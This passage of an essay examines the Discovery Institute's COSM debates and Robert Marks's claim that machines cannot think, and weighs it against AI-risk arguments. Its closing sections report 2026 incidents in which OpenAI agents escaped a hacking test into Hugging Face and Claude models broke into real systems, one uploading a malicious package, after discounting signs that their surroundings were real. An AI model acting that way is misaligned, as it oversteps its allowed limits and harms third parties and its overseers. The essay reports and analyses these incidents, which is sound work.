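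Lemoine did better when Marks said that Google's corrections to LaMDA were more evidence that computers do what they are programmed to do. Lemoine replied that of course they do, and asked, "What would be a deviation in your opinion?" Marks talked about changing the training data to remove racial bias, but didn't say what would count as a deviation. Lemoine then said that genes and environment program people in the same way. Marks agreed "to a degree", and said he would get to creativity, sentience and understanding later. Lemoine had found a weakness in Marks's argument, the same one that makes Marks's version of the Lovelace test impossible to pass.

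Still, Lemoine was an easy opponent, since few AI researchers agreed with him about LaMDA. One can also reject his claim without believing that machines can never be sentient. Later that month, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that the language models of the time were probably not conscious but that their successors might be soon. The COSM panel included nobody to defend that position.

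### Wolfram, Kurzweil and model collapse

In Mind Matters' *Register Now for COSM 2023* (2023), the institute promoted the summit by contrasting two pioneers of neural networks: Geoffrey Hinton, who regards AI as a dire threat, and Yann LeCun, who sees it as an opportunity. Several sessions were practical. Mind Matters' *Final Release of COSM 2023 Videos* (2024) describes a panel, including a General Motors AI director, that discussed how AI could reduce road deaths.

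Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, was the guest most relevant to Marks's argument. He spoke about making more of the world computable and then discussed Turing machines and language models with Gilder and Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet. Wolfram has argued since *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that human thought is one computation among many and that no natural process can compute more than a universal computer can, while Marks holds the opposite. But Wolfram was not on the panel about the limits of AI, with Marks, Dembski and Montañez. Mind Matters' *COSM 2023 Now on YouTube!* (2024) says the three had "three different views", though all of them stressed what machines lack.

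Dembski discussed digital immortality and the limits of computing power, and Marks returned to the Chinese room, according to Mind Matters' *The Limits and Possibilities of Artificial Intelligence*. Montañez discussed model collapse, a more recent topic, in which a model trained on its own output gets worse. He said that ChatGPT, shut in a room with only its own outputs to learn from, "would very quickly devolve", and that people must therefore be contributing something different.

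Researchers have shown that model collapse occurs when each generation of a model learns only from the text of the one before. But AlphaGo Zero, which Montañez had discussed in 2019, learned entirely from games against itself and became stronger than any human player. The rules of Go determine who wins, and that feedback let the program separate good moves from bad ones, whereas a model that only copies its own text has nothing to correct its errors. Developers now improve language models by training them on their own answers after checking them, for instance by running the code. Model collapse shows that a learner needs some outside standard, as people do too.

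Kurzweil also returned in 2023 and forecast human-level AI by 2029. His forecast looks less bold now than it did then, given AI's work in mathematics in 2026.

The following year's panel, on 31 October 2024, brought together Marks, Dembski and Gilder, none of whom believed machines could think, to discuss "It's Just an Apparition: Unmasking AI Hype". Walter Myers, a fellow and board member of the institute, moderated. That day's agenda also had an Amazon vice-president speaking on AI and the cloud, and McIlwain on AI agents.

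### Souls and machines in 2025

At the 2025 dinner debate, Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon at Stony Brook University in New York, argued that human beings are not machines, and Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued that they are. Richards moderated. COSM's *2025 Speakers* also lists Marks in the session, but neither of the Mind Matters reports on it mentions a contribution from him.

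Egnor argued that reason and free will "come through the brain, but not from it", as Mind Matters' *Are Human Beings Machines?* reports. He described a girl who was born without most of her brain but was fully conscious. He said epileptic seizures set off movements, memories and emotions but never a rational thought, and he cited near-death experiences in which people reported events they seemingly could not have seen.

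The girl's case shows that consciousness doesn't need a whole brain, but it could still come from the part she had. The point about seizures is weaker than it sounds, because a seizure is a burst of disordered activity and we wouldn't expect one to produce a chain of reasoning. Egnor also has to explain why dementia, alcohol and frontal-lobe injuries impair reasoning. He can say that reason has to pass through the damaged brain, but then his theory predicts the same symptoms as Shermer's.

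Shermer objected that "mind" and "soul" are placeholders that don't explain how the thing works, and he asked why people would need brains if a soul could reason without one. He put the probability of Egnor's view at 1 percent but allowed that good arguments might raise it to 10 percent, according to Mind Matters' *Skeptic Michael Shermer's (Non)-Vision of the Soul* (2025). Egnor replied that the soul has no location and that quantum mechanics is stranger than anything he had proposed. But physicists accept quantum mechanics because its predictions are correct to many decimal places, not because it is strange. Time ran out before Egnor could answer most of Shermer's questions.

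Richards then invited Gilder, who was not one of the debaters, to comment. Gilder called "determinist materialism" a superstition and "a kind of a derangement", and said it could not account for quantum theory. This treats determinism and materialism as the same idea. A materialist need not think everything is predetermined, and most physicists who accept chance in quantum theory still regard it as a theory of the physical world.

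At lunch that day Gilder had been optimistic about AI. Mind Matters' *George Gilder* reports his prediction that it will make people more productive "and thus more employable", and his view that it enhances people without usurping them. The two speeches are consistent, since a tool can be useful without having a mind. But in explaining his optimism, he said that surprise is the measure of creativity and that AI would produce "all sorts of surprising outcomes". By that measure AI would be creative, unless the people who use it get all the credit, and he didn't explain why they should.

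### The programme for COSM 2026

COSM 2026, titled "Reality Check", took place in Scottsdale on November 18–20. No account of what the speakers said seems to have appeared by early December, so only the published programme, which was subject to change, can be judged.

COSM promised in its invitation a summit "countering materialist superstitions" and quoted Albert Einstein's 1933 remark that propositions reached by logic alone are empty as regards reality. Einstein meant that knowledge of the world must begin and end with experience. Gilder can use this against people who mistake their models for the world, but it is just as awkward for Marks, who tries to deduce from a theorem what machines will never do.

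The session closest to Marks's work was "Non-Computable You: Is Human Creativity Irreplaceable?", on the Thursday morning. Richards was to moderate a panel of three colleagues from the institute: Marks, Casey Luskin and Nathan Jacobson. Luskin, a geologist and lawyer, is known for defending intelligent design, and Jacobson is the institute's director of media and COSM's art director. Marks was therefore the only computing specialist, and nobody was on the panel to argue that a machine can be creative.

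Jacobson's trade, at least, is relevant to the question. COSM illustrated the agenda with pictures whose descriptions still contain the image generator prompts, including a request for "subtle gold and green accents". Because somebody had to ask for those colors but no illustrator had to paint them, the panel could have cited the pictures as evidence for either side.

Friday's "What Makes a Mind?" looked like a real debate. It paired Richards with Gaurav Suri, a neuroscientist and visiting scientist at Stanford. In *The Emergent Mind* (2025), Suri and the psychologist Jay McClelland, who helped found the neural-network approach to psychology in the 1980s, argue that intelligence in both people and machines arises from large numbers of simple units acting on one another. Suri therefore has a worked-out alternative to the view that minds need something more than matter, and he doesn't have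 to defend what a particular chatbot said about its feelings. Myers moderated again. The agenda lists only his job at Microsoft, although the 2024 agenda listed his posts at the institute.

Josh Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, was scheduled to discuss "AI Boom or Bust?", a session on forecasting, with Andrew Mayne, who also used to work at OpenAI. Mayne had interviewed Gilder at the 2025 lunch and told the audience he was a big fan. Achiam, the guest with the closest knowledge of a leading AI company, was therefore not scheduled to appear on stage with Marks. Taylor Black, formerly of Microsoft, was to discuss AI, consciousness and human flourishing with the business adviser Bob Kelly at Thursday's lunch.

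### Whether COSM is an echo chamber

The institute advertises COSM as a place for argument. It promoted one summit under the headline *If You Fear High Tech Debates, Stay Away From COSM 2021* (Mind Matters, 2021). Its report on the LaMDA session cited Lemoine's presence as proof that COSM is not "an echo chamber for AI skeptics". The table lists the sessions that dealt mainly with whether machines can think or whether people are machines. "DI" marks people with a post at the Discovery Institute.

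| Session | Sceptics | Opponents | Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, reply to Kurzweil | Marks (DI), Montañez (Harvey Mudd), Etzioni (Allen Institute) | None on the panel | McIlwain (Madrona) |
| 2021, Larson's talk | Larson (author) | None | None |
| 2022, LaMDA | Marks (DI), Montañez (Harvey Mudd) | Lemoine (formerly Google) | McIlwain (Madrona) |
| 2023, limits of AI | Marks (DI), Dembski (DI), Montañez (Harvey Mudd) | None | Not named |
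| 2024, AI hype | Marks (DI), Dembski (DI), Gilder (DI) | None | Myers (DI, Microsoft) |
| 2025, humans as machines | Egnor (Stony Brook), Marks (DI, listed) | Shermer (Skeptics Society) | Richards (DI, Heritage Foundation) |
| 2026, Non-Computable You | Marks (DI), Luskin (DI), Jacobson (DI) | None | Richards (DI, Heritage Foundation) |
| 2026, What Makes a Mind? | Richards (DI) | Suri (Stanford) | Myers (DI, Microsoft) |

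Sceptics filled eighteen places in these sessions, while opponents filled three. Marks alone filled six. Every moderator since 2024 has held a post at the institute. Egnor, who doesn't have the label in the table, wrote his book on the soul with Denyse O'Leary, the editor of Mind Matters. O'Leary also wrote the site's report on Shermer's side of the debate, and said in it that his defence didn't seem to follow "a clearly defined track".

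The count is a little unfair to COSM, because Kurzweil and Wolfram gave their own talks and the institute's reports quote its opponents at some length. Marks called Lemoine a gentleman, and O'Leary granted that Shermer had asked "a raft of good questions". People who attend every session will hear from executives who sell AI and from at least one person who thinks a machine could have a mind, so in that sense "echo chamber" is too strong.

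But the executives mostly talk about what AI is good for, and the audience usually hears only one side of the narrower question of whether it can think. None of these sessions included a logician or computer scientist who accepts Turing's theorem but rejects Marks's conclusions from it, although that position is common in both fields. Wolfram could have argued it in 2023 had he been on Marks's panel. The 2002 book *Are We Spiritual Machines?* handled disagreement better because it gave Ray Kurzweil space to answer his four critics.

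## How Mind Matters spreads the argument and applies it to AI risk

Mind Matters turns many COSM sessions into free articles and podcast episodes. The site also covers AI throughout the year with news, essays and the podcast that Marks hosts, often with philosophy podcaster Pat Flynn.

### What the site publishes

On one day in November 2025, the front page of Mind Matters carried thirteen articles:

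| Subject | Articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI and computing | 4 | Wafer-scale chips; chatbots and children |
| Minds, souls and animals | 4 | Egnor on whether the soul exists; animal intelligence |
| Science and religion | 3 | Retracted papers; a scientist's break with the journal *Nature* |
| Education and personal finance | 2 | School choice; the 30-year mortgage |

Only the report on the debate between Egnor and Shermer directly addressed whether people are machines, and no headline mentioned superintelligence. The site's AI section has a similar mix. Of twenty articles there from about October 2025 to early 2026, five were about education, three were about whether AI is dangerous, and two said the AI boom was a bubble. One writer expected AI to make learning vastly more efficient, while another stressed its "serious limitations" in schools.

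The site's critics of AI fall into two groups. Egnor and O'Leary appeal to the soul, arguing that a machine can't think because thought isn't physical. Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College who wrote *The AI Delusion* (2018), bases his case on the mistakes programs make. He says they find patterns in data without being able to judge whether the patterns make sense, and that the real danger is that people trust them too much. A materialist can accept all of this. Smith's criticisms are also easier to check, and they can go out of date when a new model stops making the old mistakes. The site's articles about a bubble concern profits, and a technology can work even when many of its investors lose money, as happened with British railways in the 1840s.

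Mind Matters sometimes uses a technical criticism as if it supported the argument from the soul. Under the headline "AGI is a Pipe Dream", it quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that current systems have a "very superficial" understanding of reality. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) But LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, by other methods. Mind Matters treated the programmer François Chollet similarly. He had offered $1.1 million in prizes for progress on visual puzzles that the chatbots of 2024 could not solve, and the site raised the possibility that machines that think like people are impossible, "like time travel". About six months later, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on a version of the puzzles, though it used too much computing power to qualify for the prize.

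Angus Menuge, a philosopher at Concordia University Wisconsin, made a more careful argument based on the soul on Marks's podcast. In Intelligent Design the Future's *Angus Menuge* (2026), he listed five powers that he thinks machines will never have: insight into why something is true, awareness of where one's own instructions lead, free will, the ability to see that some truths are necessary, and creativity. Flynn asked what would prove him wrong, and Menuge gave two clear answers.

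One test was whether a machine could find a rule for itself and never give it up. Menuge says current systems fail because anyone can make them drop a rule by retraining them on bad data. But retraining changes the network's internal connections, so it is closer to altering someone's brain than to arguing with them, and people with brain damage can also lose the ability to do arithmetic.

Menuge's other answer was a machine that noticed it was in an endless loop and broke out without anyone adding code. AI agents already do something like this when they report that they keep repeating a failed approach and then try another, although they also get stuck. Menuge could say that such an agent isn't really aware of the loop, but then his test would no longer depend on anything an observer can see.

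### The route of *Non-Computable You*

The argument in Marks's book spread from the institute to other outlets and back. One of the institute's websites published an excerpt, *The Non-Computable Human*, in June 2022, just before Discovery Institute Press published the book. In his letter offering lectures, Marks (2026) lists about thirty radio, television and podcast interviews that followed in less than seven weeks, mostly with talk-radio stations. The Mind Matters podcast replayed some of them in July and September 2022, and again the next year in *Why You Are Non-Computable*.

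The magazine Salvo then ran *Siri, Am I Just a Meat Computer?*, an article by a Discovery Institute editor who disclosed having helped edit the book. The article repeats Marks's lemon example but gives a religious reason for his conclusion. It says that readers are non-computable largely because "you are made in the image of God".

On February 20, 2023, The Federalist, a conservative online magazine, published David Weinberger's favourable review of *Non-Computable You*. Mind Matters' *“Non-Computable You” Reviewed in The Federalist* reported it the same day and encouraged readers to buy the book. Weinberger's only reservation was that the technical and historical chapters might appeal less to some readers. He repeated Marks's claim that AI can't see the joke in the headline "Tuna Biting Off Washington Coast", which today's chatbots explain without difficulty. The Federalist's *Why Artificial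 Intelligence Can Never Outpace Humans* allows for such progress but says it proves only that programs are getting better at "mimicking understanding". If so, the headline was never evidence that AI lacks understanding, because explaining the joke would not have counted as understanding.

| Date | Step | Independent of the institute? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Excerpt | No |
| June–August 2022 | Press tour | Mostly; the host Michael Medved is a fellow of the institute |
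| July 2022–August 2023 | Podcast replays | No |
| Undated, after publication | Salvo article | The magazine is, but the writer isn't |
| February 2023 | Debate on *The Agenda*, Ontario public television | Yes |
| February 2023 | Review in The Federalist | Yes |
| February 2023 | Mind Matters report on the review | No |
| February, 2024 or later | Talks at Memphis University School | Yes |
| July 2025 | Talk at an IEEE conference in Bali | Yes |
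| March and September 2026 | Related episodes on the institute's intelligent design podcast | No |

Most of the independent outlets let Marks present his argument without assessing it. Memphis University School's *Marks Explores Mind-Body Problem and AI* says the school's symposium presents speakers from a perspective consistent with its Christian tradition. Several of his university talks were for the Christian ministry Cru and its faculty branch, Faculty Commons. The Bali audience was technical, as the IEEE is the main professional society for electrical engineers. On *The Agenda*, Marks discussed whether ChatGPT was conscious with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the physicist Max Tegmark, a more demanding pair than he usually meets at COSM.

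It is hard to say how many people the argument reaches, because neither Marks nor the institute seems to publish audience figures for the site or the podcast. Marks notes that the book was Amazon's top seller in "Artificial Intelligence & Semantics", but a book may not need many sales to lead so narrow a category. No major publication seems to have run a detailed review by a logician or computer scientist who rejects his conclusion. Specialists ignore most popular books, so the lack of such a review is little evidence of the book's quality either way.

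Each month, the institute now also shares one new and one older Mind Matters episode on its podcast Intelligent Design the Future. According to the notes to *What Separates AI From the Qualities of the Human Mind* (2026), Mind Matters seldom discusses intelligent design explicitly but covers ideas "central to the theory".

That older episode, which the institute reran in March 2026, shows a drawback of reusing old material. The guest, Selmer Bringsjord, one of the inventors of the Lovelace test, said that none of his predictions about AI had turned out false and that systematic reasoning about the infinite was "utterly and totally out of the question for an AI". He said this when OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was still among the best models. By the time of the rerun, language models had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants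 have to prove statements about infinitely many numbers.

In the same episode, Flynn admitted that although he was convinced by an argument that formal thinking can't be a physical process, it didn't give him a clear idea of what AI systems would be able to do. That position is sensible and much more modest than the subtitle of Marks's book, *What You Do That Artificial Intelligence Never Will*.

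### Military AI and access to politicians

Marks's best-documented contacts with government concern weapons. In *The Case for Killer Robots* (2020), another Discovery Institute Press book, he argues that the United States must keep developing lethal AI because its rivals will do so regardless. He thinks some weapons need to act on their own because a human operator would be too slow or out of contact. He told interviewers that AI is neither good nor bad, and that the people who write and use it are responsible for what it does.

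He gave more than thirty interviews about the book in five weeks. Then, in March 2020, he spent three days in Washington giving briefings on AI and electronic warfare. He visited the offices of Senators John Cornyn and Ted Cruz, the White House deputy chief technology officer, the Hudson Institute and the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank. In April 2024 he met three Republican congressmen on a visit hosted by Van Hipp, who chairs a defence lobbying firm. Jay Richards, the institute fellow who moderates at COSM, also holds a post at Heritage, and Bret Swanson, a former editor of Gilder's technology newsletter, has held one.

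These contacts show that Marks and his colleagues can get a hearing, but not that they have changed any policy. Cruz does not seem to have adopted Marks's calm view of AI. In September 2026, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with a public warning, and Cruz then called the risk "scary as hell", according to Fortune (2026).

The case for military AI is in tension with the idea that a machine without a mind is harmless. Marks wants lethal AI because it would be effective, and he doesn't think it needs to understand anything to be effective. His engineering work suggests another reason for caution. In *Exponential Contingency Explosion* (2022), Samuel Haug, Marks and Dembski argue that the number of situations a system can face grows exponentially as the system becomes more complex. Ten sensors that each read yes or no can produce 1,024 combinations of readings,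 and thirty can produce more than a billion. Designers soon cannot check every situation, so they should expect more behaviour they neither foresaw nor wanted.

### What Marks and his colleagues say about danger

Marks has played down the idea of an AI takeover for nearly a decade. *Not to Worry–AI Isn’t Going to Take Over* (Marks, 2017) reassured readers of The Stream, a Christian website, and Mind Matters republished it in 2023. *Chicken Little AI Dystopians* (Marks, 2021) compared people who fear AI to the hen who thought the sky was falling. The title of Mind Matters' *AI Isn’t Going to Destroy the World (or Save It, Either)* (2024) sums up his position. In Mind Matters' *Robert J. Marks on The Laura Ingraham Show* (2023), he says that AI will not "become sentient and take over the world" and that people can use it for good or evil.

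On a Fox podcast that April, he said the actual danger was programmed bias. According to the programme's summary, he thought AI should pose no threat as long as people knew the consequences. But in his paper on contingencies, published the year before, he explained why people often won't know them.

The site's fullest recent treatment of human extinction is an October 2025 series by Brendan Dixon, a software architect and fellow of the Bradley Center. It reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In Mind Matters' *Can an AI Really Develop a Mind of Its Own?* (2025), Dixon says that goals and desires require a sense of self and that language models don't have one. He concludes that the fear of an AI with harmful goals has "no basis in the real world".

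Dixon thinks AI is dangerous in other ways. Mind Matters' *The Real Threat AI Poses to Us Is Created by Widespread Abuse* (2025) describes a teenager who killed himself after encouragement from ChatGPT, and a Detroit man who spent more than 30 hours in jail because facial-recognition software misidentified him. These harms are serious, and Dixon is right that talk of superintelligence can distract from them, but they don't show that the larger danger is imaginary. He proposes that technology should make us better people and that we should speak up for humans, which gives the companies that build AI little to do.

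When Mind Matters discusses rules for AI, it mostly focuses on particular harms. It has discussed requiring AI companies to record where their training images came from and pay the artists, and it has published a software engineer's argument that chatbots are unsuitable for children. Marks, however, argues against a ban on AI weapons.

The warnings from inside the industry became much blunter in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). That figure is one expert's judgement, and nobody can measure such a probability. Marks does not appear to have responded to it.

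### Does AI need a mind to be dangerous?

Dixon's argument depends on what he means by a goal. A chess program keeps choosing moves that lead to a win, whatever its opponent tries, even though it doesn't want to win in the way a person does. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires goals only in this sense, as outcomes that a system steers towards despite obstacles. An essay in Skeptic describes the worry as being about a machine that "just doesn't care about humans, or about anything else". Its example is IBM's Watson, which beat its human opponents at *Jeopardy!* even though it didn't know that it was playing a game. Marks says much the same about Watson to show that it understood nothing.

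Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works. In Science News Explores' *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree*, he compares people who build AI to King Midas, warning that we ask for what we think we want and may get what "nobody asked for and nobody wanted". Midas's gift turned his daughter to gold even though it had no feelings about her.

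Dixon also argues that materialists can't consistently believe an AI could have dangerous goals. He says that if the mind is a by-product of the brain, goals are only labels we attach to actions after the fact. But on that view the people who started the First World War had no goals either, and millions still died, so an AI could also be dangerous without goals in this sense.

A better argument from "AI cannot think" to "AI is no threat" is that if machines can't create anything new, perhaps they can't outwit people who are determined to stop them. This is a claim about abilities, so evidence can count against it, and AI's new results in mathematics already do. The argument also leaves out dangers that don't depend on outwitting anyone, such as viruses, which have killed millions of people without inventing anything in Marks's sense.

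In 2026, tests of AI models led to unintended break-ins. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to PBS. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

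Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. The incidents did not come close to threatening human survival, but they show that a system can do unintended harm in the real world whether or not it feels or understands anything.

Marks already had a reply to cases like these. He has said that everything went wrong in *2001: A Space Odyssey* because of faulty programming, "not the computer deciding to take over". Anthropic's staff likewise set the tasks, made the configuration error and told the models that nothing was real. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is not part of Marks's circle, also rejected the story of machines gone rogue when PBS asked her about the OpenAI break-in. Marks's reply is therefore a good answer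 to anyone who thinks the models rebelled.

It doesn't make the models safer, though. In the film, the computer HAL kills four of the five astronauts on board, and the harm is the same whether the cause was malice or bad programming. The configuration error also explains only how Claude reached real systems, not why it continued despite signs that they were real.

Menuge came close to saying this on the podcast. Someone at one of his talks had asked him why AI systems can't follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He answered that the systems don't understand such principles, so there is "no guarantee that they can hold on to them". Marks objected only that the laws were badly thought out, since a robot that had to prevent all harm would attack a policeman who drew a taser on a criminal. If Menuge is right, a machine's lack of understanding is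 a reason to worry more about what it will do.

Whether the danger comes only from misuse also matters for policy. Rules against misuse target people with bad intentions or careless habits, such as scammers and lawyers who cite invented cases, but Anthropic's testers were trying to make AI safer. After the break-ins, both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to PBS. These safeguards control the systems themselves, and they make sense whether or not the systems have minds.
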